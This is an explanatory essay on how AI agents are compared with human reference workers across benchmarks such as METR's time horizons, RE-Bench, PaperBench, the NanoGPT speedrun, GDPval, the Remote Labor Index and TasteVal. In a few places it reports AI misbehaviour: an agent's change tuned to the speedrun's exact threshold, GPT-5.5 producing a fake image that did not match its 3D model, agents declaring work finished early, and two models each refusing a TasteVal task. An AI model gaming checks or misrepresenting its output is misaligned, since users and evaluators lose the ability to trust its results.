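Suppose it takes 75 minutes to learn a repository and 5 minutes to fix each issue after that. A contractor hired for one issue needs 80 minutes, 16 times as long as a maintainer. If the same contractor stays for 30 issues, the total is 225 minutes, or 7.5 minutes per issue, and the ratio falls to 1.5. In this example the contractor is as able as the maintainer, and the ratio is large only when all the time spent learning the repository is counted toward a single issue.

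An agent that starts each task afresh is in the position of a contractor hired for one issue, even if it has already fixed many others. Onboarding takes the agent less time, because it can read in minutes what takes a person hours. The main problem is that it may produce the wrong fix because it doesn't find something it needs or has no access to it.

Albanie expects this disadvantage to shrink considerably once agents have better access to project information. Employees learn a project from chat threads, emails, plans, meetings and old issues, but the agents in METR's tests had little of this material. Companies had kept it in forms meant for people, and sharing it with an AI raised security problems. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang" and predicts that agents given access to it will gain at least most of the benefit that people get from onboarding. They could benefit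 more than people do, since an agent could read thousands of emails and a hundred related repositories before starting work. Because many long and valuable tasks depend on such knowledge, Albanie predicts that time horizons will rise sharply above METR's trend and then grow more smoothly.

OpenAI's o3 did later score above the long-run trend. But METR measured o3 on self-contained tasks, where a project's history hardly matters, so the result is weak evidence for Albanie's explanation.

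The five issues give Albanie's argument mixed support. The contractors' extra time fits it well, but the agents could read the repository and still failed most of the tasks, so access to information was not their only problem. Some of what maintainers know may also never have been written down, so agents could not load it. Albanie acknowledges that METR's hiring probably selects for people who are good at this sort of work, which would make its maintainers faster than contractors even after equal onboarding.

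Kwa and colleagues suggest that agents could also gain context by working on one project for long enough. New employees often need weeks before they contribute much. An agent that could handle a month-long task might likewise learn a project on the job and then do work that requires context.

### What 27 hours of contractor time is worth

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days. If that person were a contractor, and contractors always took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, the same tasks would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours (27 ÷ 18 and 27 ÷ 5). With Albanie's tenfold gap, they would take 2.7 hours.

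This calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same as tasks get longer, and METR's data give reason to doubt that. On the four issues, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences vary much less than the ratios, and they are what one would expect if a newcomer needs about 80 minutes to get started, however long the task, and then works at nearly a maintainer's speed. In that case, 27 hours of contractor time would equal about 25 hours and 40 minutes of maintainer time.

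A second small comparison supports the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose time labels assume some familiarity with the code. Four tasks were labeled as taking under 15 minutes, which the researchers convert to an estimate of 3.9 minutes. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on these, a geometric mean of about 33 minutes and more than eight times the estimate. On the two tasks labeled one to four hours, contractors averaged 132 minutes, 1.1 times the estimate of 120. Dividing 27 hours by that ratio gives about 25 hours.

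These labels are guesses at how long someone with a few hours' familiarity with the code would take, not measured maintainer times, so a real maintainer might have been faster on the longer tasks too. Still, given both comparisons, a ratio from five-minute fixes probably doesn't apply to a task that takes several days.

The extra time a newcomer needs could also grow with the size of the task. Changing one function requires knowing that function and its neighbours, while a redesign may require knowing the whole system and why earlier designs failed. A newcomer who misunderstands the goal of a long task can waste days instead of minutes. The first part of Issue 9, which took nearly four hours of maintainer time, would have been the best test of whether the extra time grows, but METR has no contractor time for it.

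A more basic difficulty with converting the 27 hours is that METR's main time-horizon tasks are self-contained, so no maintainer has years of relevant history to draw on. Contractors still lose some time getting oriented. In recordings of 50 attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. That overhead should matter much less on a task of many hours. The conversion therefore makes sense only as a prediction of how big a job, measured in maintainer time, an agent with a 27-hour horizon could do on an established project if its success there still followed contractor time.

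The models have also changed. A 27-hour horizon is about 40 times o1's, so the relationship found for o1 may no longer hold. But the shortage of context has not obviously gone away. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, though that standard covers much more than context. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates even larger gaps, of 33 and 41 times, between extrapolated METR-style horizons and those on internal work at OpenAI and Google. These ratios compare 80% horizons on different kinds of task, so they don't measure how much slower a contractor would be than a maintainer.

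A range from 1.5 to about 25 hours is too wide to be useful for planning. The low end fits an agent doing many small fixes in an unfamiliar project, because a contractor would spend most of the time on each fix learning the project. For a single long task that is mostly new work, the figure is probably much closer to 27 hours.

### Contractor or maintainer?

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post about the time-horizon paper, argues for comparing agents with maintainers. According to the post, most software work requires context, so an agent has to match people who have that context before it can automate their jobs. It also argues that METR's self-contained tasks remove the advantage that context gives people in real work, and that METR should instead use tasks that need a normal amount of context and measure how long they take people who know the project.

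This is a good objection to using the time horizon to predict when a team could replace its members, but a weaker one to using it to measure capability. A contractor and an agent both start with the instructions and files they receive, so comparing them shows what each can do from the same starting point. METR can also recruit similar contractors for every task in a large suite. Maintainers are fast only on their own projects, so a suite drawn from 100 projects would need 100 sets of maintainers, some of whom would know their code much better than others.

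For practical decisions, the best reference is whoever would otherwise do the work. A company choosing between an agent and a freelancer should use the freelancer's time, including the hours spent learning the code. The same applies to a team whose only maintainer has just left, because a new hire wouldn't be as fast as the maintainer was. If the maintainer is available, the agent has to save the maintainer time to be worth using.

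Reviewing an agent's work takes some of the time it saves. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each solution. Suppose a maintainer reviews an agent's fix for 3.5 minutes and, if it isn't mergeable, does the job from scratch. On a 5-minute issue, the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. On a 20-minute issue, the threshold is about 18%. The first threshold is probably too high, since easier issues were quicker to score, but both leave out the time spent briefing the agent and waiting for it. Kwa's January note for METR (2026) lists prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand among the things researchers would have to time before turning a horizon into a speedup.

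Handing Issue 1 to the contractor could have saved the maintainer at most five minutes, minus review time, so an agent that matched the contractor would barely help the maintainer.

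## Eight-hour attempts and longer efforts in AI research engineering

Much of AI research engineering, unlike fixing a bug, has no clear end point. Someone who has made a training program 10% faster can usually keep working and make it 12% faster. Evaluators who compare an agent with a person on such work therefore have to decide how long each may spend on it. In METR's RE-Bench, the time allowed determined which of them scored higher.

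METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering. In one, the participant speeds up a program that fine-tunes a language model, training it further on new data. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post about another machine-learning benchmark, these experts could use AI assistants, so the reference human was an expert with access to the AI tools of 2024.

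The tasks have different units, such as seconds or error rates, so METR put every result on a common scale. The solution that participants start from scores 0, and a strong reference solution prepared in advance scores 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If the starting solution is 20% accurate and the reference solution is 60% accurate, an attempt that reaches 50% scores 30/40, or 0.75. An attempt that beats the reference scores more than 1. About 82% of the experts' attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

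With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents gained much less from extra time. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helps explain their early lead.

### Where the clock stops

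These invented scores follow the same pattern as METR's results:

| Time allowed | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 32 hours | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The agent quickly tries the obvious improvements and then finds little else. The expert spends the first two hours reading the code and setting up experiments, which keeps the score low at first but leads to improvements later. The expert's score overtakes the agent's somewhat before eight hours. An evaluator who stops the clock at two hours would report that the agent is far better than the expert, and one who stops it at 32 hours would report that the expert is far better. Both reports would be correct, because each compares the scores at a single time limit.

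The ratios can also mislead. In the table, the agent's fourfold lead at two hours is a gap of 0.30, while the expert's twofold lead at 32 hours is a gap of 0.60. Early ratios are large partly because the expert's score is still close to zero.

Another problem with the two-hour comparison is that the experts' scores probably understate what they could have done under a real two-hour limit. All of their attempts lasted eight hours, so their two-hour scores come from partway through a longer attempt. Someone with eight hours may sensibly spend two of them reading, whereas someone with only two hours would probably try a quick improvement first.

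The 32-hour figure has a different weakness, since no single expert worked for 32 hours. METR added up the time across separate attempts, and the experts' result is the best of four eight-hour attempts. An expert who kept going could have built on the first day's work instead of starting again, so RE-Bench doesn't show how far one expert would get in four days.

### PaperBench followed people for longer

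*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did let people continue for days, and the curves crossed much later. Each task is to reproduce the results of one of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the original code. An AI judge grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements drawn up with one of the paper's authors. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

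For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three attempts at each of four papers and assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The AI agent, built on OpenAI's o1, ran for 36 hours.

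The agent, o1, led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still working to understand the paper, and overtook the agent after 24 hours. On the three papers with a full set of human results, they reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Those 48 hours include time when a participant's experiments ran unattended, for example overnight. Starace and colleagues graded all the attempts after one week and let only the best of the three on each paper continue. So the later part of the human curve describes the most successful of three well-matched specialists, and a typical participant would probably have overtaken o1 later, if at all.

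The agent's curve depended heavily on its setup. Most of the models often stopped early, either treating the work as finished or giving up on a problem. In the standard setup, o1 averaged 13.2% across all 20 papers. When Starace and colleagues removed its option to stop early and changed its instructions, the average rose to 24.4%. Raising the time limit from 12 hours to 36 then added less than two percentage points.

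### When more time means a better score

A time cap affects optimisation tasks differently from pass-or-fail tasks. If the task is to fix a bug, a cap turns slow successes into failures, which is one source of the failed attempts that ErnestScribbler tried to account for in METR's time horizons. But once the cap is long enough for everyone who can fix the bug, extending it doesn't change how many people succeed.

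On an optimisation task, a person who runs out of time after eight hours still gets a score instead of failing, and the evaluator can use that score without guessing how much longer the person needed. However long the limit is, though, more time might improve the result, so "human level" means very little unless the evaluator states how long the human worked.

Some evaluators turn optimisation tasks into pass-or-fail tasks. For example, they may count an agent as successful if it reaches a score that people typically achieve in eight hours. This lets them put the task on the same scale as a bug fix, but an agent that barely reaches the threshold gets the same credit as one that far exceeds it. The threshold is also based only on how long the human worked, so the evaluator still has to decide how much time, computing and money the agent may use.

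### Measuring the crossing in money

Hours are an awkward unit for agents because an evaluator can run one copy for ten hours or ten copies for one hour, possibly at the same cost. Starace and colleagues estimated that 12 hours of o1 on one PaperBench paper cost about $400, not counting the cost of the machine it worked on. At $150 an hour, that would pay for less than three hours of an expert's time. A comparison at equal cost would therefore favour o1 much more than one at equal hours.

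In July 2026, METR proposed measuring the crossing point in money. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which spending on the agent produces the same improvement as spending on people. Smaller budgets are better spent on the agent, and larger ones on people. The costs include language model use, computing for experiments, and human wages.

For example, suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of labour. An agent makes it 1% faster for $500, then finds nothing more however long it runs. At a budget of $500, the agent gains 1% and people gain 0.2%. At $2,500, both gain 1%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

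The amount saved is smaller than the horizon. A sensible buyer would spend $500 on the agent and then switch to people. The $500 buys what would otherwise have cost $2,500, so the agent saves $2,000. More generally, the time to switch is when another dollar spent on people would buy as much improvement as another dollar spent on the agent.

Running the agent again wouldn't double the gain in this example. METR compares optimisation to picking apples from a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but leaves none for a second run to pick. People are slower but can reach higher. If that is accurate, agents will lead on small budgets and people on large ones, as they did in RE-Bench and PaperBench.

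### What a 1% gain costs on NanoGPT

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

Nobody had kept a full account of the hours behind those records, so METR estimated them. It interviewed two contributors who had together set 25 of the records, and asked about six records in detail. The contributors recalled spending 5 to 40 hours on each of the six, or about 140 hours in all. Those six records brought a combined improvement of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours.

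METR also used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes, discussions and timing logs. These estimates averaged about 10 hours per 1% for the more recent records. On the six records METR could check, the model's total was 37% too low, and its estimates for individual records matched the contributors' figures only weakly. One contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a small change, which the model estimated had taken about 7 hours.

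METR therefore multiplied the AI's estimates by 1.58, the ratio between the two totals. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which turns the AI's estimate of 10 hours per 1% into a range of about $1,600 to $3,900. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the six remembered records represent the rest.

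The hours include dead ends, which took up most of the contributors' time, but leave out much of the thinking in between. One contributor, with 18 records, estimated about 500 hours of background thought and conversation over the year. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of about 24 hours that the contributors reported for the six records. If other people worked the same way, the true figure for a 1% gain would be roughly twice METR's.

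The reference human here is much closer to a maintainer than to a newly hired contractor. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup, and they know the program well. The contributor with 18 records needed about 70 hours for the first, mostly to learn the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes for the latest, though the contributor called the latest unrepresentative. Someone new to NanoGPT would have to spend time on that learning before achieving anything, so an agent's expenditure horizon would look longer with a newcomer as the reference.

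### What the agents found

METR then ran agents built on six models, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had access to 32 chips, cost up to $10,000 and lasted up to five days. Because training times vary randomly, an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that only look faster. METR re-timed each claimed improvement at least 40 times to filter these out.

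GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had no gains left after re-timing, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found genuine gains of about 1.5% and 1%. People had spent an estimated $250,000 of labour on the speedrun by then, so these agents contributed about as much as one or two typical human records.

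The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas mergeable. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change stopped updating part of the model just before it reached the target, a trick closely fitted to the contest's exact threshold. Counting only mergeable ideas, Opus 4.8's speedup was about 0.9% and GPT-5.5's about 0.5%. At METR's rate, people would have charged about $2,250 and $1,250 for those speedups.

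The horizons depend strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people can deliver 1% for $1,000, they overtake both agents almost immediately. Reducing the human cost 2.5-fold shortens the Opus 4.8 horizon more than 27-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The middle row relies on an estimate built from two interviews and an AI judge, so it is better read as an illustration of the method than as a measurement.

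The agents' own costs have little effect on their horizons. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their chips wastefully. Suppose a better setup made everything four times cheaper for the agent. That is equivalent to making people four times more expensive and then dividing all the amounts by four. People are four times more expensive in the bottom row of the table than in the middle row, so the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400 / 4, or $3,600, compared with the original $3,300. For GPT-5.5 it would be $2,350 instead of $2,300. These agents have almost stopped improving by the time people catch up, so the horizon depends mainly on how much they found and what people would charge for it.

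METR left computing costs out of the human side of the comparison. This seems fair, since the two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. Over 25 records, their combined spending averaged roughly $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of labour.

NanoGPT is also an unusually convenient problem because it has one agreed measure of success, results take minutes to check, and progress has come in small, regular steps. If progress on another problem comes from one breakthrough after months of failure, evaluators can't easily estimate what the next 1% improvement would require. AI companies may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself, which would make the agents look stronger. However, agents had already contributed to the starting record, so some of the easy gains were gone, which would make these agents look weaker.

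### If the curves stop crossing

The expenditure horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If an agent leads at every budget tested, from $100 to $10,000 and beyond, the evaluator can say only that the horizon is longer than the largest of those budgets. Comparing prices directly would be more useful, such as $800 per 1% improvement for the agent and $2,500 for people. METR notes that if agents kept such a lead across frontier AI research and development, the work would count as automated under many existing definitions.

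On NanoGPT, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early, but the newer GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. People would still overtake them eventually if human gains stay proportional to spending, as METR assumes, because going from $1,000 to $2,000 would double what people achieve but add only one more fixed gain for the agent. METR bases this assumption on a fairly narrow stretch of the speedrun's history, though, and doubts that it would hold over a wider one. If human progress also slows as the easy ideas run out, people would overtake the agents only at a higher level of spending, or possibly not at all.

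The TasteVal results point in that direction, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts even though people had far longer than RE-Bench's eight hours. That result no longer fits a pattern in which agents lead for the first few hours and people overtake them over the following days. But the two benchmarks have different tasks, and an AI agent did the coding for TasteVal's human researchers, so TasteVal mostly compares how well people and models choose what to try.

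Curves can also show how much an agent helps the person using it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

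The reference human in this pilot is a person with an older AI, so the 1.8 measures the uplift from a better model, not from having AI at all. METR compared how long the two groups took to reach the same result, whereas RE-Bench compared results after the same time. METR's approach avoids a problem with comparing final scores, where a small difference can represent hours of work if the last few seconds are much harder to remove from the script's running time than the first few. The clock also counted only active human time, unlike the timesheets in PaperBench. A participant could therefore record a shorter time by letting the AI run alone for longer, which saves labour but may not get the project finished any sooner.

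### METR's results in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is a large change from RE-Bench, where experts were slightly ahead of the agents after eight hours and gained more from further time.

If an agent only matches people when they reach the time cap, and the people are still improving faster, they would soon pull ahead. If the agent already has a clear lead and is also still improving, extra time may not help the people catch up. The update's general finding is good evidence that agents can compete with skilled people over the length of the human attempts, but weaker evidence about projects that last for weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.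 When nobody has attempted a task, there is no data on human progress from which to project how people would do with more time.

The models did worse on work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, where METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Speed matters little there, because a design that misses the point of the research is useless however quickly the agent produces it. In another exercise, which compared the models more directly with people, they scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, fell short of human performance.

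One likely reason for the difference is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. A program can't check a choice of research direction in this way, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Optimisation tasks leave out most of this choice, because the evaluator has already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

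METR had only a few judgement tasks, and Faisal notes that this makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". On NanoGPT, METR could re-time a claimed improvement 40 times and discard it if it was only noise. To judge a proposed evaluation, METR has to ask researchers who know the field, and they may disagree.

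## Experienced experts, freelancers and best attempts as the standard

Most professional work, such as a legal memo or an animated advertisement, cannot be scored by running time or an automatic check. Evaluators can instead ask people to compare an agent's finished work with a professional's, but the result depends on whose work the judges see beside the agent's. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with experienced professionals on one benchmark of this kind, but did as well as freelancers on only 1.7% of projects on another.

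### GDPval: one experienced professional per task

The 39% comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI built to test AI on paid computer-based work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and real estate agents. The occupations belong to the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP.

OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of professional experience, and they averaged 14. They also needed a record of promotion, professional recognition and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

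Each expert turned real work into a task by writing a request, attaching any files and supplying a finished deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The experts estimated that the tasks take about seven hours on average. At least three reviewers checked each task, and the experts revised it in response.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human and AI deliverables without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess the source anyway, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. This much disagreement pulls scores toward 50%, since a grader who can't tell which deliverable is better will pick the weaker one about half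 the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at first, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as the expert's or better. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

Some newer results based on these tasks compare models only with each other. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, the firm's adaptation of the tasks. On the Elo scale it uses, which is also used in chess, a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses no human deliverables, so its ratings don't show how often either model would match a professional.

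### What a 50% rate shows about a median worker

A model that wins or ties half the time is still slightly behind the experts, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good experts tie in 14% of comparisons, each wins 43%, and so each wins or ties 57%.

The experts are not median workers, however. Suppose their work is one standard deviation better than a median worker's on average, and everyone's work varies by one standard deviation from task to task. A median worker would then beat the experts in about 24% of comparisons, so a model would need to win only that share to match the median worker. GPT-5 had already won more than that, though it lost most of its comparisons.

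Nobody has measured how the experts' work compares with that of typical workers in their occupations. Their long experience and promotions suggest that they are better than most, but a manager with 14 years of experience may be worse at building spreadsheets than a junior colleague who does it every day. OpenAI could measure this by giving the same requests to a random sample of workers in each occupation and including their files in the same blind comparisons.

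The overall rate also combines very different tasks. A model that always wins in half the occupations and always loses in the other half scores 50%, and so does a model that is evenly matched with the expert everywhere. In GDPval, win rates varied widely by occupation and were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

The expert also had more context, because they had written the request and knew exactly what it meant. To test how much GPT-5 relied on the detail in these requests, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out details such as where to find certain data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, largely because it had difficulty inferring the missing context. But a professional new to the task would probably have done worse with the short requests too, so the experiment doesn't show how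 GPT-5 compares with a newcomer.

GDPval leaves out much of a worker's job, including all tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. A model could therefore match a median worker on every GDPval task and still be unable to replace that worker.

Even on these tasks, a win rate says little about time saved until someone accounts for the review. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and does the task personally whenever the result isn't good enough, the average time is:

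4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, or 1.2 times if every human deliverable also gets a 109-minute review. The original formula would give a speedup of about 1.8 at GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% win-or-tie rate, if running the model and reviewing its output took as long as before.

### The Remote Labor Index: work that freelancers had already delivered

The 1.7% comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and paid them $41 on average for each sample of past work. The final benchmark has 240 projects, mostly from these freelancers, in areas such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis.

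The freelancers had logged an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, just over a year of full-time work, though they may have worked elsewhere too. On average, their projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI agent receives the brief and the input files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators imagine the client's view rather than asking an actual client, and the majority decides.

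The reference human here is a freelancer represented by his or her better work. The freelancers chose which samples to offer and had an obvious reason to offer good ones. They may also have revised the original work after talking to the client, whereas the agent gets one written brief and one attempt.

The agent Manus led the first results with 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Many failures were easy to see, as when some agents submitted eight-second videos for a brief that asked for eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%.

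The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well they could judge close cases, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. An average evaluation took 11 minutes, which is enough to notice that seven minutes of a video are missing. Flaws in nearly professional work take longer to find, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex.

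Scores stayed low through early 2026 and then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. So the number of projects on which the best agent matched the freelancer rose from six to about 100.

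The human work stayed the same, so the rise reflects better models and better conditions for them. By July, the evaluators gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They had also added a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might, so the first could revise it.

People still had to judge the work. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had tuned on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the picture didn't match it.

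### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one benchmark and 1.7% on the other

The choice of reference humans doesn't explain the difference. GDPval's professionals had far more documented experience than the freelancers, so if experience were the main factor, GPT-5 should have done worse on GDPval.

The grading doesn't explain it either. Both benchmarks count a tie as a success, and GPT-5 would have scored much higher on GDPval if graders had judged only whether the work was acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the deliverables that had lost to the human version. They rated nearly half of them acceptable but weaker, and another 23% better than the human version. Adding both groups to GPT-5's 39% gives about 82%. The remaining losses were bad or worse, and about 3% of all losses were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

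Freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and Brand and Burnham suggest that this contributes to the lower scores, but the July results give reason to doubt it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. A skilled person can quickly transcribe music that a model can't transcribe at all, while a model may take minutes to finish coding that would take a person hours. For the same reason, METR's time-horizon method would not work on this benchmark.

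Limited time and tools held the agents back somewhat. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and better tools but still scored only about 4%.

The kind of work is the most likely explanation. GDPval consists mainly of research, writing and office documents, which were already strengths of language models. The Remote Labor Index is mostly visual and audio work, partly because it excludes projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software. Agents' early successes included report writing, data collection and code for interactive charts, which are close to GDPval's tasks. Agents also did well at some visual and audio work, including some sound editing and generating images such as logos.

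Both scores could therefore be accurate. GPT-5 was competitive with experienced professionals on documents but far behind ordinary freelancers on 3D models and animations. An evaluator who reports only "39% against experts" or "1.7% against freelancers" leaves out the type of work, which accounted for most of the difference between the scores.

### TasteVal: the best of two or three researchers

TasteVal, which tests the planning of machine-learning experiments, compares models with the researcher who did best on each task. The researchers made 24 attempts in total across eight tasks and directed the same AI coding agent as the models did.

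At least some of the humans were not used to working through an AI coder. Another AI system rejected experiment proposals that were too vague for the coder to follow or that told it how to write the code. The best human attempts averaged 5.6 rejected proposals, while the leading models averaged fewer than one. Across all the researchers, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so they were learning the setup as they worked. Rejected proposals used no computing time, though, so the unfamiliar setup may have had little effect on their scores.

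Jaffe and Sherburn measure success in two ways. The computing ratio is the computing that the best human needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing that the model needed. The final score compares their final solutions, regardless of speed, on a scale from 0 for a deliberately weak solution to 1 for the best human solution.

| Researcher | Computing ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|
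| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best human on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is far ahead of the best human on speed but only 14% ahead on the final result. It is the only model in the table whose computing ratio is clearly above 1. For Fable 5.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 3.70, so it could be slower than the best human or much faster. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of the eight tasks, and their scores cover the other seven.

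The humans were still better at some parts of the research. The strongest first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

The tasks also gave quick and reliable feedback, which suited the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's computing ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the humans could see the scoring method and would presumably have been slower without it.

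### How a "best attempt" raises the standard

The best of several attempts sets a higher standard when there are more attempts or when experts' scores vary more. If the scores follow a bell curve, two experts' scores differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The better score therefore averages half that gap, or 0.56 standard deviations, above the mean. The best of three averages 0.85 above, and the best of ten averages 1.54.

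For example, suppose experts average 60 points on a task with a standard deviation of 10, and a model always scores 67. The model beats 76% of experts. Its chance of beating several experts at once is 0.76 multiplied by itself once for each additional expert:

| Experts who try the task | Average best score | Chance that the model beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 76% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 57% |
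| 3 | 68.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 75.4 | 6% |

The model usually beats one expert or the better of two, but it usually loses to the best of three, even though it is better than three-quarters of the experts. The average best-of-three score is at about the 80th percentile, well above the 50th that Google DeepMind researchers chose for their "Competent" level of AI and below the 90th that they chose for "Expert".

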